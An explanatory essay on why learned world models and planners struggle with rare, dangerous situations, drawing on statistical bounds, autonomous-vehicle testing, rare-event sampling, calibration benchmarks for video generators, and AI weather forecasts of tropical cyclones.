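Planners do not always exploit a model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task that involves swinging a two-part pendulum upright, and found only small differences over three training runs. It suggests this is because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanning at every step made up for the model's inaccuracies. Replanning starts each prediction from a real state, so errors have less time to build up. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a related precaution in the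 robot system World4RL, which starts its imagined rollouts from keyframes to limit how far errors compound. However, Frauenknecht and colleagues warn that short predictions can make a planner short-sighted. And replanning helps only if the agent can still change course when it notices the error.

### Correcting the model with new data

Many researchers would reply that the problem cures itself. An agent that goes where its model is wrong collects data there, and the next version of the model will be better in exactly those states. Ross and Bagnell turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee:

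1. Plan with the current model.
2. Collect new transitions, half by running the resulting policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution $\nu$.
3. Refit the model on all the data so far and return to the first step.

After enough rounds, the ratio $c_{\hat\pi}$ disappears from the bound, leaving only $c_{\pi'}$. Ross and Bagnell conclude that the algorithm either finds a good policy or shows that no available model fits the combined data and a richer type of model is needed. In contrast, a model trained once on a fixed data set can have low training error and still produce a bad policy.

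In tests on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and to circle with its nose pointing inwards, the algorithm learned good policies with all three exploration distributions. Training on a fixed data set gave good hovering with only one of the three. An older method that used an expert's demonstrations only in the first round stopped improving early, which shows that the half of the data that came from exploration also mattered.

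Kieto's results support the reply too. After the model was retrained on the policy's own games, its count of tower falls was within 16% of the real count, and its error in the heroes' positions after 200 steps was 2.4 times smaller. With the policy's training otherwise unchanged, the retrained model raised the share of real games the policy won by 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 14.7).

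New data alone were not enough, since the two runs that collapsed were already retraining the model on the newest games. The collapses stopped when Kieto removed the penalty for deaths and added a term that kept the policy close to the version with the best record in real games. The final policy won 70% of its games from that side of the map. The process used about 46,000 real games, most of them to decide which version of the policy to keep.

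### When the first visit is the disaster

When Kieto's policy loses a game, the only consequence is a restart. *Physical AI* lists rewards, resets and exploration with tolerable losses as requirements for improving a policy through new experience. The robot on the bridge has no reset, and its losses from exploring would not be tolerable.

Ross and Bagnell's guarantee covers the average cost of the policies from all $N$ rounds, or the cost of the best policy. A crash in the first round adds only $1/N$ of its cost to that average, and the next round begins with an undamaged helicopter. Even in simulation, Ross and Bagnell ended a training run if the helicopter strayed too far from its hovering position, because a real helicopter would have had to recover from straying that far.

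On the early-morning schedule, the robot has a 5% chance of falling on each crossing, so on average its first fall comes on the twentieth. Until it falls, each new record is of a safe crossing and slightly lowers the model's estimate of the risk. The estimate doesn't rise until the first fall, which destroys the robot.

One fall may not change the plan. If the engineers simply add new crossings to the log of 100,000, the pooled model's estimate reaches 1%, where the detour becomes the better choice, only after about 23,400 more crossings and nearly 1,200 falls. If they gave the new data half the total weight, as Ross and Bagnell do, the combined rate would be about 2.5%, well above that threshold. But they would still need enough falls to estimate the rate on the new schedule.

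Losing one robot this way can be reasonable for a company that has many. If one fall were enough to make the planner take the detour on icy mornings, the average cost per trip would drop from about 50 to about 1, and the savings would make up for the lost robot in about 20 trips. A company with only one robot would have no later trips on which to recover the loss.

Experience also corrects only some of the model's errors. The planner avoids states whose danger the model overestimates, so it doesn't collect the data that would correct the error, as in Malik and colleagues' argument about exploration. If the model underestimates a danger, the planner visits the state and collects that data, but when the state is hazardous, the visit itself causes the harm.

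Dann and colleagues take active correction further by training a second policy whose reward is the model's own error, so it seeks out the transitions the model predicts worst. With their method, policies trained only in the learned model came close to the best possible reward on all four simulated control tasks. When the model was instead trained on data collected by an ordinary reward-seeking policy, they failed on three of the four. This is good evidence that looking for errors works better than waiting to run into them. But in the bridge example, a policy rewarded for the model's errors would drive onto the ice as often as it could.

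Engineers can correct the model in time if they have data on the hazard that were collected without a fall, such as records of wheels slipping on an icy car park. These data help only if the model learns to connect a slip on flat ground with a fall from a bridge. For the flooded bridge, the robot's log contains no comparable warning, and the first crossing that could provide one might destroy the robot.

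## How many observations does it take to know a rare transition?

The robot's engineers would still know very little about the risk after one safe crossing of the flooded bridge. They would need 299 safe crossings in a row before a standard 95% upper bound on the chance of a fall dropped below 1%, the threshold below which crossing is better than taking the detour. Bounding the risk of rarer events takes far more trials, and every method of reducing that number depends on knowledge from some other source.

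### Three safe crossings

Suppose every crossing of the flooded bridge ends in a fall with the same unknown probability $p$, whatever happened on earlier crossings. The probability of $n$ safe crossings in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. A long safe run would be surprising if $p$ were high, so engineers can rule out every value of $p$ that gives the run they saw a probability below 5%. The largest value left satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

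$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After three safe crossings the bound is 63%. For large $n$ it is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Safe crossings in a row | 95% upper bound on the risk | Chance of such a run if the true risk is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 22% |

A bridge with a true risk of 0.5% is worth crossing, since the expected penalty is 5, compared with 10 for the detour. But the robot would have only a 22% chance of surviving the 299 crossings needed to show this. A company with spare robots could allow one fall, though it would then need 473 crossings to reach the same bound.

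It takes far fewer observations to show that a crossing is dangerous than to show that it is safe. A single fall in the first five crossings gives a 95% lower bound on the risk of just over 1%, which is enough to choose the detour. The icy bridge is also a rare state, but the log contains 100 icy crossings with about 50 falls, so the risk is between roughly 40% and 60%. That is enough evidence for any model that can recognise ice to choose the detour.

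The calculation assumes that the crossings are independent and equally risky. Three crossings on one afternoon, in the same shallow water, are closer to one observation than to three, and engineers can learn little from them about a deeper flood.

### Conditions nobody has recorded

The bound applies to a hazard the engineers have already thought of. They may also want to know how often the robot will meet conditions nobody has recorded. I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

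Suppose a robot noted the state of the bridge on 200 trips. It was dry on 150, wet on 40, icy on five and foggy on two. Hail, a fallen branch and a sheep each turned up once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next trip brings something new is the number of conditions seen exactly once, divided by the number of trips:

$$\frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{3}{200} = 1.5\%.$$

To see why, take each trip out of the log in turn and check whether its condition appears anywhere in the rest. It would have been new on three trips out of 200. More formally, if condition $x$ has probability $p_x$ on each independent trip, then

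$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N_1}{N}\right] = \sum_x p_x (1-p_x)^{N-1},$$

and the right-hand side is the expected probability of meeting a condition that $N-1$ earlier trips did not contain.

This is only a total, and we can't tell from the counts what the new conditions are or how dangerous they would be. If the robot crossed anyway and always fell, the new conditions would lower its score by an average of 15 points per trip. If they were all like the sheep, they might not lower it at all.

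The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort conditions. If they recorded the exact temperature, every trip would be unique, so the estimate would be 100%. If they recorded only whether the robot fell, three safe crossings would count as the same result seen three times. No result would have been seen exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new result would be zero. The zero-failure bound for the same three crossings is 63%.

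### Two worlds with the same log

The log alone cannot determine the outcome of a particular unseen transition. Suppose two worlds, $M_0$ and $M_1$, are identical except when the bridge is under water. In $M_0$ the flooded bridge is sound, but in $M_1$ its middle span has washed away and any robot that tries to cross will fall. The log $D$ contains no flooded crossing.

In either world, the probability of the log is a product with one factor for each choice of action and one for each transition:

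$$P(D \mid M) = P(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\, T_M(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

The only factor that differs between the worlds is the one for crossing in a flood, and it never appears. So $P(D|M_0) = P(D|M_1)$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(M_1|D)}{P(M_0|D)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_0)}.$$

A log of any size leaves the odds between the worlds unchanged. Held-out crossings from the log cannot distinguish the worlds either, because a model that predicts a safe crossing in a flood and one that predicts a certain fall can have the same reliability curve and score on those crossings. Similar reasoning shows why coverage cannot be guaranteed in every state.

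Any method that chooses an action from this log must also behave the same way in both worlds. Suppose it crosses with probability $q$. In $M_0$, its average loss from unnecessary detours is $10(1-q)$. In $M_1$, crossing is worse than the detour by 990, so its average loss is $990q$. No value of $q$ makes both losses smaller than 9.9, so any method loses at least 9.9 on average in at least one world.

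The answer therefore has to come from assumptions, though some are much better than others. Engineers might assume that moving water pushes a robot on a bridge the same way it does in a shallow ford. They could then measure the force in the ford, where a slip does no harm, and check the assumption on other structures.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to the System Safety mailing list, argues that people should ask how much failure-free operation adds to the claims they could already make, because nobody builds a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence beforehand. Suppose the engineers think there is a 90% chance that the flooded bridge is as safe as the dry one and a 10% chance that it is as dangerous as ice. The expected risk is 5%, so the robot should take the detour. After three safe crossings, the expected risk falls to 0.7%, and crossing becomes the better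 choice.

The engineers needed three crossings instead of 299 because they had ruled out every risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2. If a flood swept away one robot in twenty, three robots in a row would still get across 86% of the time, and the engineers would never have considered that level of risk. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that better calibration cannot recover a hazard outside the possibilities a model represents.

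### The scale of the problem in driving

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars in 2016. Their benchmark was the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. The formula for the flooded bridge gives the same answer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

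Paddock said that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions (Fortune, 2016). Ten million miles without a death would leave an upper bound on the death rate of about 27 times the human rate.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes even more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it takes 5 billion miles to establish a 20% improvement. A fleet that good would be involved in about 44 deaths over that distance. The paper criticizes such estimates for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes another method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

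The same scarcity affects training. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) note that dangerous events are rare and that driving involves a very large number of variables. If a bridge were described by just ten yes-or-no conditions, such as darkness or high wind, there would be 1,024 combinations, and testing each to the 1% bound would take about 306,000 safe crossings in total. They add that a safer vehicle produces fewer dangerous events to learn from, which makes the next improvement harder.

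They also prove a theorem about gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. At each step, training averages the parameter changes that the examples in a batch call for. Suppose ordinary examples contribute nothing to this average in expectation, so that they add only noise. Liu and Feng compare the full average with one that sets the contributions of ordinary examples to zero. Both are right on average. But if the typical size of a contribution is the same for dangerous and ordinary examples, the variance of the full average is larger by a factor of at least

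$$\frac{1}{P(B)} = 10^{r},$$

where $P(B)$ is the probability of a dangerous event and $r = -\log_{10}P(B)$ is what they call its rarity. For ice on the bridge, the factor is 1,000. They describe this growth as exponential, which is true of $r$. In terms of the probability itself, halving the frequency of the event doubles the factor.

Liu and Feng accept that real training meets these conditions only approximately. Removing the noise also doesn't add any icy crossings, so a network trained this way still has only 100 to learn from.

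There is far more evidence about driverless fleets now than there was in 2016. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, counted 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Its rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 0.01 per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.23 for human drivers in the same areas. That works out to about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. The top of an exact 95% interval around three crashes is about 0.04 per million miles, well below the human benchmark, so chance is a very poor explanation of the difference. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that outsiders can check and methods from peer-reviewed papers.

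The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes as a separate category, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. Even if none of the 220.6 million miles had involved a death, the bound would be 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate that RAND used. The fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so its total would have passed the threshold of 275 million miles in early July 2026. But that threshold applies only to a record without deaths, and the national rate includes types of road largely missing from Waymo's data. Waymo also pools miles from several versions of its software, so the latest version has driven only part of the total.

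We would learn almost nothing from two hundred million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco about whether a car can safely cross a snowy or icy bridge. The cities in the data have no appreciable snowfall, as Waymo acknowledges, so snow is missing from both its own record and the human benchmark. Quartz (2026) reports a similar reservation from analysts, who note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

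### Sampling dangerous events more often

Engineers don't have to wait for ice to form. In importance sampling, they make a rare condition common in the test and then correct for having done so. If events have probability $P$ in the world and $Q$ in the test, the average of any quantity $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f(X)] = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[f(X)\,\frac{P(X)}{Q(X)}\right],$$

provided that the test can produce every event that matters.

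Testers could ice the bridge for 100 of 200 test crossings, and about 50 robots would fall on the ice. Ice is present on 0.1% of ordinary trips but half of the test crossings, so each icy crossing gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The falls on ice then add $50 \times 0.002 / 200 = 0.0005$ to the estimated risk per ordinary trip, which matches the true value. It took 100,000 logged trips to collect as many icy crossings.

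Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed, but it adds no information about ice. The frequency of ice has to come from weather records, and its effect on the robot has to come from real crossings or a simulator that reproduces them. If the engineers ran their 100 icy tests inside the pooled world model, the robot would fall at that model's rate of 0.0006, and they would reach the wrong answer faster.

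The method also becomes unreliable in complicated scenes. In a traffic scenario, many vehicles each make many choices, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all those choices. Suppose there are 100 independent choices and each ratio has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.1. The average squared weight is then $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, and a few runs with very large weights dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng report that importance sampling can suffer "severe inefficiency" for this reason.

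In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published a way to reduce this problem in *Nature*, called dense reinforcement learning. It trains virtual vehicles to create dangerous situations around the car under test, using only the moments that matter for safety. The test car is real and the surrounding traffic is virtual, according to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing such vehicles. In trials on tracks that imitated city and motorway driving, the method made testing thousands of times faster, according to the University of Michigan (2023). Without it, a car would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to meet dangerous situations repeatedly, as estimated by CCAT, a transport research centre at the same university.

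The test car's responses are therefore real, while information about how other drivers behave comes from recorded traffic that includes some accidents and near misses. The recordings are a good source for dangerous lane changes, but they can't show how often a hazard occurs if it is missing from them. Liu and Feng also warn that inaccurate simulated behaviour can make a vehicle look safer or more dangerous than it is.

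### Extrapolating from milder events

Extreme value theory uses moderately bad events to estimate the probability of worse ones. Engineers choose a high threshold $t$ and fit a standard curve to the amounts by which past values exceeded it. For many distributions, once $t$ is high enough,

$$P(Y > t+y \mid Y > t) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape of the tail. When $\xi$ is zero the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

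Suppose the river often rises above a mark on the bank, and the bridge deck is 3 metres above that mark. With $\sigma = 0.5$ metres and $\xi = 0$, a flood that passes the mark has a 0.25% chance of reaching the deck. With $\xi = 0.2$ the chance is 1.9%, and with $\xi = -0.1$ it is 0.01%. A few dozen floods may not be enough to tell these values of $\xi$ apart.

This method estimates how often the rare event happens from common floods, by assuming that the largest floods follow the same curve. That assumption may be reasonable for a river until a dam upstream fails. The method also needs a measured quantity that rises as the disaster gets closer. River records can be used to estimate how often water reaches the deck, but not what the water then does to a robot.

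### Scenes from learned simulators

Learned driving simulators can now generate the missing scenes. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout or a written description, and the simulator produces matching camera images and lidar (laser distance measurements). Waymo's examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a flooded street with floating furniture, and an encounter with an elephant.

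Most of this knowledge came from Genie 3's training on a very large collection of videos, not from Waymo's fleet. Waymo says this training lets it explore situations its cars have never observed. The two-worlds argument does not rule this out, since the videos are data too. If some of them show cars stalling in deep water, they provide evidence about floods that is missing from Waymo's own log.

The evidence extends further for some questions than for others. A simulator can generate a flood to test whether the driving system recognises water on the road and stops, and the water mainly has to look right for that test. To predict whether the car would keep its grip in 30 centimetres of moving water, the simulator has to get the forces right, and ordinary videos rarely record the water's depth or how the driver steered and braked. Waymo's announcement gives no accuracy figures for the rare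 scenes.

The generated scenes also don't show how often such events really occur. If an engineer requests 1,000 floods, the simulator produces 1,000, and the proportion that end in a crash is only the simulated risk of a crash given a flood. In a perspective article with no experiments of its own, Ma and colleagues argue that the probability of an imagined hazard still needs support from observations or calibrated predictions, and that a model trained on extra rare events needs its probabilities recalibrated afterwards.

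### Physics for the weather, a learned model for the search

Weather researchers have found a more cautious use for a learned model. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) estimated the frequency of extreme heat waves in France and the American Midwest. Their method, AI+RES, combines PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model that works from physical equations, with a neural network trained on 100 years of PlaSim's output. It works as follows:

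1. Start 400 PlaSim simulations on 2 July, each with slightly different initial conditions.
2. At intervals of five days, use the neural network to make 100 quick forecasts from each simulation of the heat in the first week of August.
3. In the later rounds, copy the simulations with the hottest forecasts and stop the least promising ones. Change each copy slightly so that it develops differently.
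4. Continue all the surviving simulations in PlaSim.
5. Count the heat waves at the end, with weights that correct for the copying. If the method deliberately made four copies of one simulation, each would count for about a quarter.

PlaSim simulates every heat wave in the final count, and the neural network only allocates computing time. If the network's forecasts are poor, the weighted estimates become noisier, but with enough simulations they still converge to PlaSim's probabilities.

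Lancelin and colleagues could check this because PlaSim needs little enough computation to run 50,000 times without any selection. With only 400 simulations, AI+RES gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years. The same number of ordinary PlaSim runs was accurate only up to about once in 50 years. For events that occur once in 10,000 years, AI+RES generally reduced the computation needed by more than a hundredfold, although on one of the two measures the reduction was much smaller for France, falling to tenfold for the rarest heat waves.

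They also had the neural network simulate 50,000 summers alone. Its frequencies were wrong even for heat waves that occur about once a decade. The network was good enough to identify which simulations were more likely to reach extreme heat, but not to replace the physics-based model. Extreme value theory, applied to 400 PlaSim summers, gave ranges that contained the right answer. However, for the rarest events those ranges were up to four times wider than the ones from AI+RES, and they varied greatly depending on which summers were in the sample.

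In AI+RES, the information about unprecedented heat comes from PlaSim's equations, and Lancelin and colleagues leave open how well PlaSim's rare events match those of the real atmosphere. Engineers could divide the work on the flooded bridge in the same way, using a learned world model to pick out dangerous runs and a physical simulator to compute what the water does to the robot. They would still have to test the simulator against measurements of real water, which they could take in the ford.

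## How do current world models behave in rare situations?

Current world models are often miscalibrated even when the correct probabilities are easy to work out, and their predictions get worse where training data are scarce. The best learned weather models do better and now locate tropical cyclones more accurately than a leading physics-based system, though they still underestimate the storms' wind speeds. They may also depend on examples of strong storms somewhere in their training data.

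### Games of chance

It is hard to tell whether a video model has the right probabilities for what happens next in a busy street, because nobody knows the true ones. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses games of chance, whose true probabilities are known. It tests six leading video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super, by giving them a still picture and a short description, such as a die about to roll across a wooden box. Each model produced 32 videos from the same picture, with only the random seed changing.

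Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the result of each video three times, and the majority answer counted. It agreed with a human reader on 152 of 162 videos. Some videos had no usable result, for example because a card showed two suits at once or the roulette ball vanished. For the rest, Sadeghi and colleagues compared the observed fractions $\hat p_i$ with the true probabilities $p_i$ using the total variation distance,

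$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat p_i - p_i|,$$

which is the share of the probability that is in the wrong place. A model that rolls a four every time has a distance of 5/6, or 0.83. Even a fair die would average about 0.16 over 32 rolls, so they also tested whether each gap was too large to be due to chance.

| Setting | True probabilities | Models with enough usable videos | Significantly miscalibrated |
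|---|---|---|---|
| Ball falling through pegs, realistic | bell-shaped over 11 bins | 5 | 3 |
| Ball falling through pegs, animated | bell-shaped over 11 bins | 5 | 4 |
| Ball at a fork | 1/2 each | 6 | 2 |
| Person at a T-junction | 1/2 each | 6 | 2 |
| Double pendulum, left or right | 1/2 each | 0 | – |
| Die | 1/6 each | 6 | 6 |
| Card suit | 1/4 each | 4 | 4 |
| Lottery ball | 1/20 each | 6 | 4 |
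| Roulette colour | red and black 18/37 each, green 1/37 | 6 | 3 |

Of the 44 combinations, 28 were significantly miscalibrated, usually because the model put too much probability on a few outcomes. Veo 3.1 rolled the same number every time and sent the walker the same way in all 32 videos. No model was good at everything. For example, Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 matched the even odds at the fork, sending the ball left 15 times and right 15 times, but it drew the same lottery ball in all 25 of its usable videos.

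The other 16 combinations may also be miscalibrated, because with 32 videos the test reliably detects only large errors. For the falling ball, about half of the probability would have to be in the wrong place for the test to reliably detect it. The results also exclude the unusable videos, which might have changed the fractions. But even if every unusable video had shown the result most favorable to the model, all six models would still have been further from the truth than a calibrated model would be by chance.

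Part of the cause seems to be guidance, a setting that makes a video follow its description more closely. Sadeghi and colleagues varied it for the die in Cosmos3-Super. At the lowest level, the distance was 0.17, about what a fair die would give, but a third of the videos were unusable. At the highest level, every video was usable, but the distance was 0.51. Once guidance reached a fairly low level, the die almost never landed on six. Adjusting a model until its videos look right may therefore make its probabilities less accurate.

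Each setting tests calibration in a single situation, and errors in different situations can sometimes cancel out in an average. Overconfidence in every setting doesn't cancel out, because average calibration pools predictions by their stated probability. Veo 3.1 gave one face of the die a probability close to 1, while a fair die lands on that face one time in six. If a model does the same with cards and lottery balls, the outcomes it gives a probability close to 1 will happen much less often than predicted, whichever card or ball they involve. Many current video models therefore lack even average calibration in settings like these.

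In these tests, several models gave rare outcomes too much probability. A ball falling through the pegs should reach each outermost bin only about once in 1,000 drops, but SeeDance-2.0 put far too much probability on the two leftmost bins of the animated board. In roulette, the ball should land on green 2.7% of the time, but it did so in 14% of the usable videos from WAN-2.7, 15% of those from SeeDance-2.0, and 6 of the 12 from Cosmos3-Super. HappyHorse-1.0 never produced green in 31 videos, but a fair wheel would also go 31 spins without green 43% of the time. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that engineers who use such models to stress-test robots or cars could miss rare dangers, and the roulette results suggest that they could also see far too many.

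This test would be much harder to run on the bridge. A video model doesn't output a probability of falling, so engineers have to generate many futures and count the falls. The true risk on the dry bridge is 1 in 10,000. By the zero-failure formula, engineers would need about 30,000 videos without a fall to show that the model's predicted risk is no higher than that, whereas CaliBench used 1,728 videos in total.

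These generators also start from a picture and text and don't take a robot's action as input at each step, so they are world models only in a loose sense. A planner needs a model that responds to actions, and such models can fail in additional ways.

### Invented futures where data are thin

Most companies do not disclose their video models' training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the errors occur where data are scarce. Nicklas Hansen and Xiaolong Wang built both the data set and the model for *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, so they could check this. Their data set holds 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking, mazes and arcade games, with the action and reward recorded at every step. They trained a 350-million-parameter model, similar in design to Dreamer 4, on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing.

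They use "hallucination" to mean a prediction that looks convincing but does not match what the simulator would do, and they found three kinds.

A world model may get the scene wrong before it predicts anything. Given a maze that was not in its training data, it can put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze it was trained on, so everything it then predicts happens in the wrong maze.

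A world model may also ignore the action. Its predicted video looks plausible but would look much the same whatever the robot did, as with the model of the quay. Hansen and Wang detect this by shuffling the actions among the recorded examples and measuring how much the prediction error rises. If the error rises by less than 10%, they count the model as ignoring the action.

A prediction can start well and then break the rules of the environment. In the game Pong, for example, the predicted ball may jump back into play after a player scores. Hansen and Wang report that this happens most often in states with little data.

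They argue that all three are problems of coverage. On maps of four tasks, a warning signal for bad predictions was strongest at the edges of the region covered by the training data. This evidence is indirect because the maps show the signal, not the error itself. For misperceived scenes, more direct support comes from a comparison of encoders, the part of a model that compresses each picture. The encoder Hansen and Wang trained reproduced pictures from familiar tasks very well but pictures from unseen tasks badly. Four general-purpose encoders, trained on far larger and more varied collections, did about equally well on both.

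More data on a task does not necessarily mean better coverage, though. The number of training frames for a task barely predicted where the model would fail, while the distance from a case to the nearest training examples was a better predictor.

### Warning signals from inside the model

Hansen and Wang looked for signs of a bad prediction that engineers could measure while the model runs, without knowing the right answer. They tested three:

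1. Turn the predicted latent state $\hat z$ into a picture, encode the picture again and measure how far the result has moved, $\|\hat z - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z))\|$. A prediction unlike anything in the training data tends not to survive the round trip.
2. The model builds each prediction in several steps, starting from noise. Measure how much its estimate still changes in the later steps.
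3. Repeat the prediction with different random noise and measure the spread of the results.

Busy scenes raise all three signals, so each was divided by the usual amount of movement in the task. On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, the absolute rank correlation between each signal and the quality of the model's predictions was about 0.80, which is strong for signals that need no extra training.

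Hansen and Wang also checked whether the signals could pick out particular kinds of failure. When the failure was a prediction that diverged from the real scene, the signal was higher for the failing case than for a good one 92% to 94% of the time, but the amount of movement alone did about as well, at 93%. They counted a prediction as divergent if it was no better than repeating the last frame, which is hard to beat when little is moving, so some of the signals' success may come from detecting still scenes. For ignored actions, the signals did better than movement alone, at 87% to 89% against 80%.

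The third signal has another weakness. Hansen and Wang treat spread between random seeds as a sign of ignorance, but a perfect model of a fair die would also produce widely spread results. The spread can also be small when the model is wrong. Veo 3.1 rolled the same number in every video, so a signal based on spread would not have detected the error.

### Fifty new recordings per task

The signals can also guide data collection. Hansen and Wang had a planner search for actions that maximized the round-trip signal, carried them out in the simulator and trained the model on what happened. They recorded 50 attempts at each task this way and compared the result with 50 attempts from other sources. A planner then used each model on the ten unseen tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

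| New training data | Quality of predicted video (0 = same as a frozen frame) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by the warning signal | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these together | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

Without any expert, targeted data raised the planning score from 0.276 to 0.325, about 90% of what expert or human recordings achieved. This supports the idea that a model can be used to identify what it hasn't learned, and that training on data that fills those gaps improves planning.

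The planning scores in each row come from only 30 attempts, three per task, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. Hansen and Wang also caution that they tested a fairly small model on simulated tasks only, and that larger models and real robots with noisy sensors might behave differently. None of the scores measures how often something disastrous happened.

### How forecasters check an ensemble

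Weather forecasting offers a harder test, because the real atmosphere shows every day whether the predictions were right.

Forecasters express uncertainty by running the same model many times with slightly different starting conditions or random noise. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. If 10 of 50 members predict that a storm will hit a certain coast, the forecast probability is about 20%.

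Forecasters can check an ensemble's calibration by ranking the actual outcome among its members' predictions. Suppose 50 members predict the wind speed at some place. The actual speed can fall below all of the predictions, above all of them, or in any of the 49 gaps between them, which makes 51 possible ranks. If the ensemble is calibrated, each rank should come up about 2% of the time. Forecasters plot the ranks from many places and dates in a histogram. A U shape means the actual speed falls outside the ensemble's range too often, so the members are too close together. A hump in the middle means they are too spread out. If the highest rank is especially common, the forecast winds are too weak.

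A flat histogram indicates only average calibration. The histogram can be flat even when forecasts are too weak in one region and too strong in another, because the errors can cancel, as they did for the two shops.

Forecasters also want an ensemble to be sharp, so they use a score that combines the two, called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For members $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and an actual value $y$, one version is

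$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{\sum_{k}|y-x_k|}{N} - \frac{\sum_{j<k}|x_k-x_j|}{N(N-1)}.$$

The first term is the average error of the members, and the second, which is subtracted, measures their spread. Lower scores are better. Suppose the wind reaches 30 metres per second. Three members that predict 20, 25 and 30 have an average error of 5 and a spread term of 3.3, so they score 1.7. Three members that all predict 25 have the same average error but no spread, so they score 5.

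### Cyclones in the right place with weak winds

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to 178 tropical cyclones and uses the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a leading physics-based system, as the comparison. Cyclones are a good example of a rare state because they occupy only about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations.

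One test covered 125 storms from 2021 to 2023 and used Google DeepMind's GenCast and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3. The other covered 53 storms in 2025 and used a newer version of GenCast and another DeepMind model, FGN. Each model made about 50 forecasts per storm, running 15 days ahead.

The location score measures how much of a probability map, built from the ensemble members' predicted positions, lay where the storm went. In 2025, FGN did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of storms, and GenCast did better on 78%. The earlier models also did better, but less often, with GenCast ahead on 68% of storms and FourCastNet 3 on 58%.

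The 2025 results also suggest that learned models do well beyond ordinary weather. Chalumeau and colleagues calculated the CRPS for wind, pressure and related quantities, both over the whole globe and around each cyclone. FGN and GenCast improved on the physics-based system by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally. If these models had gained their good average scores by neglecting rare states, the improvement should have been smaller near cyclones.

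Both models tended to underestimate the strongest winds in the earlier part of the forecast, while the average error of the physics-based ensemble stayed below 10%. Their rank histograms for 2025 were U-shaped at intermediate lead times, which means the real wind fell outside the range of the ensemble too often, especially above it. The physics-based ensemble was instead too spread out.

A model can score well overall and still do poorly in the most dangerous part of a storm. In the earlier test, GenCast's CRPS around cyclones was 3% to 5% better than FourCastNet 3's for most of the forecast, but GenCast underestimated the peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did.

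The weak winds may come more from the training data than from the rarity of the storms. The models learned mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that underestimates cyclone winds. The 2025 models had some further training on ECMWF's more detailed data, which has stronger winds, but their predicted storms stayed close to ERA5 in strength. Chalumeau and colleagues do not say that ERA5 caused the bias. If it did, training on more ERA5 storms would not help, because those storms would also be too weak.

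The models learned that cyclones with stronger winds have lower pressure at the centre. The rank correlation between wind speed and central pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's data. FGN's result is striking because its training scored each quantity at each place separately. Calibrating quantities one at a time doesn't guarantee that a model will get their combinations right, but FGN came close for wind and pressure.

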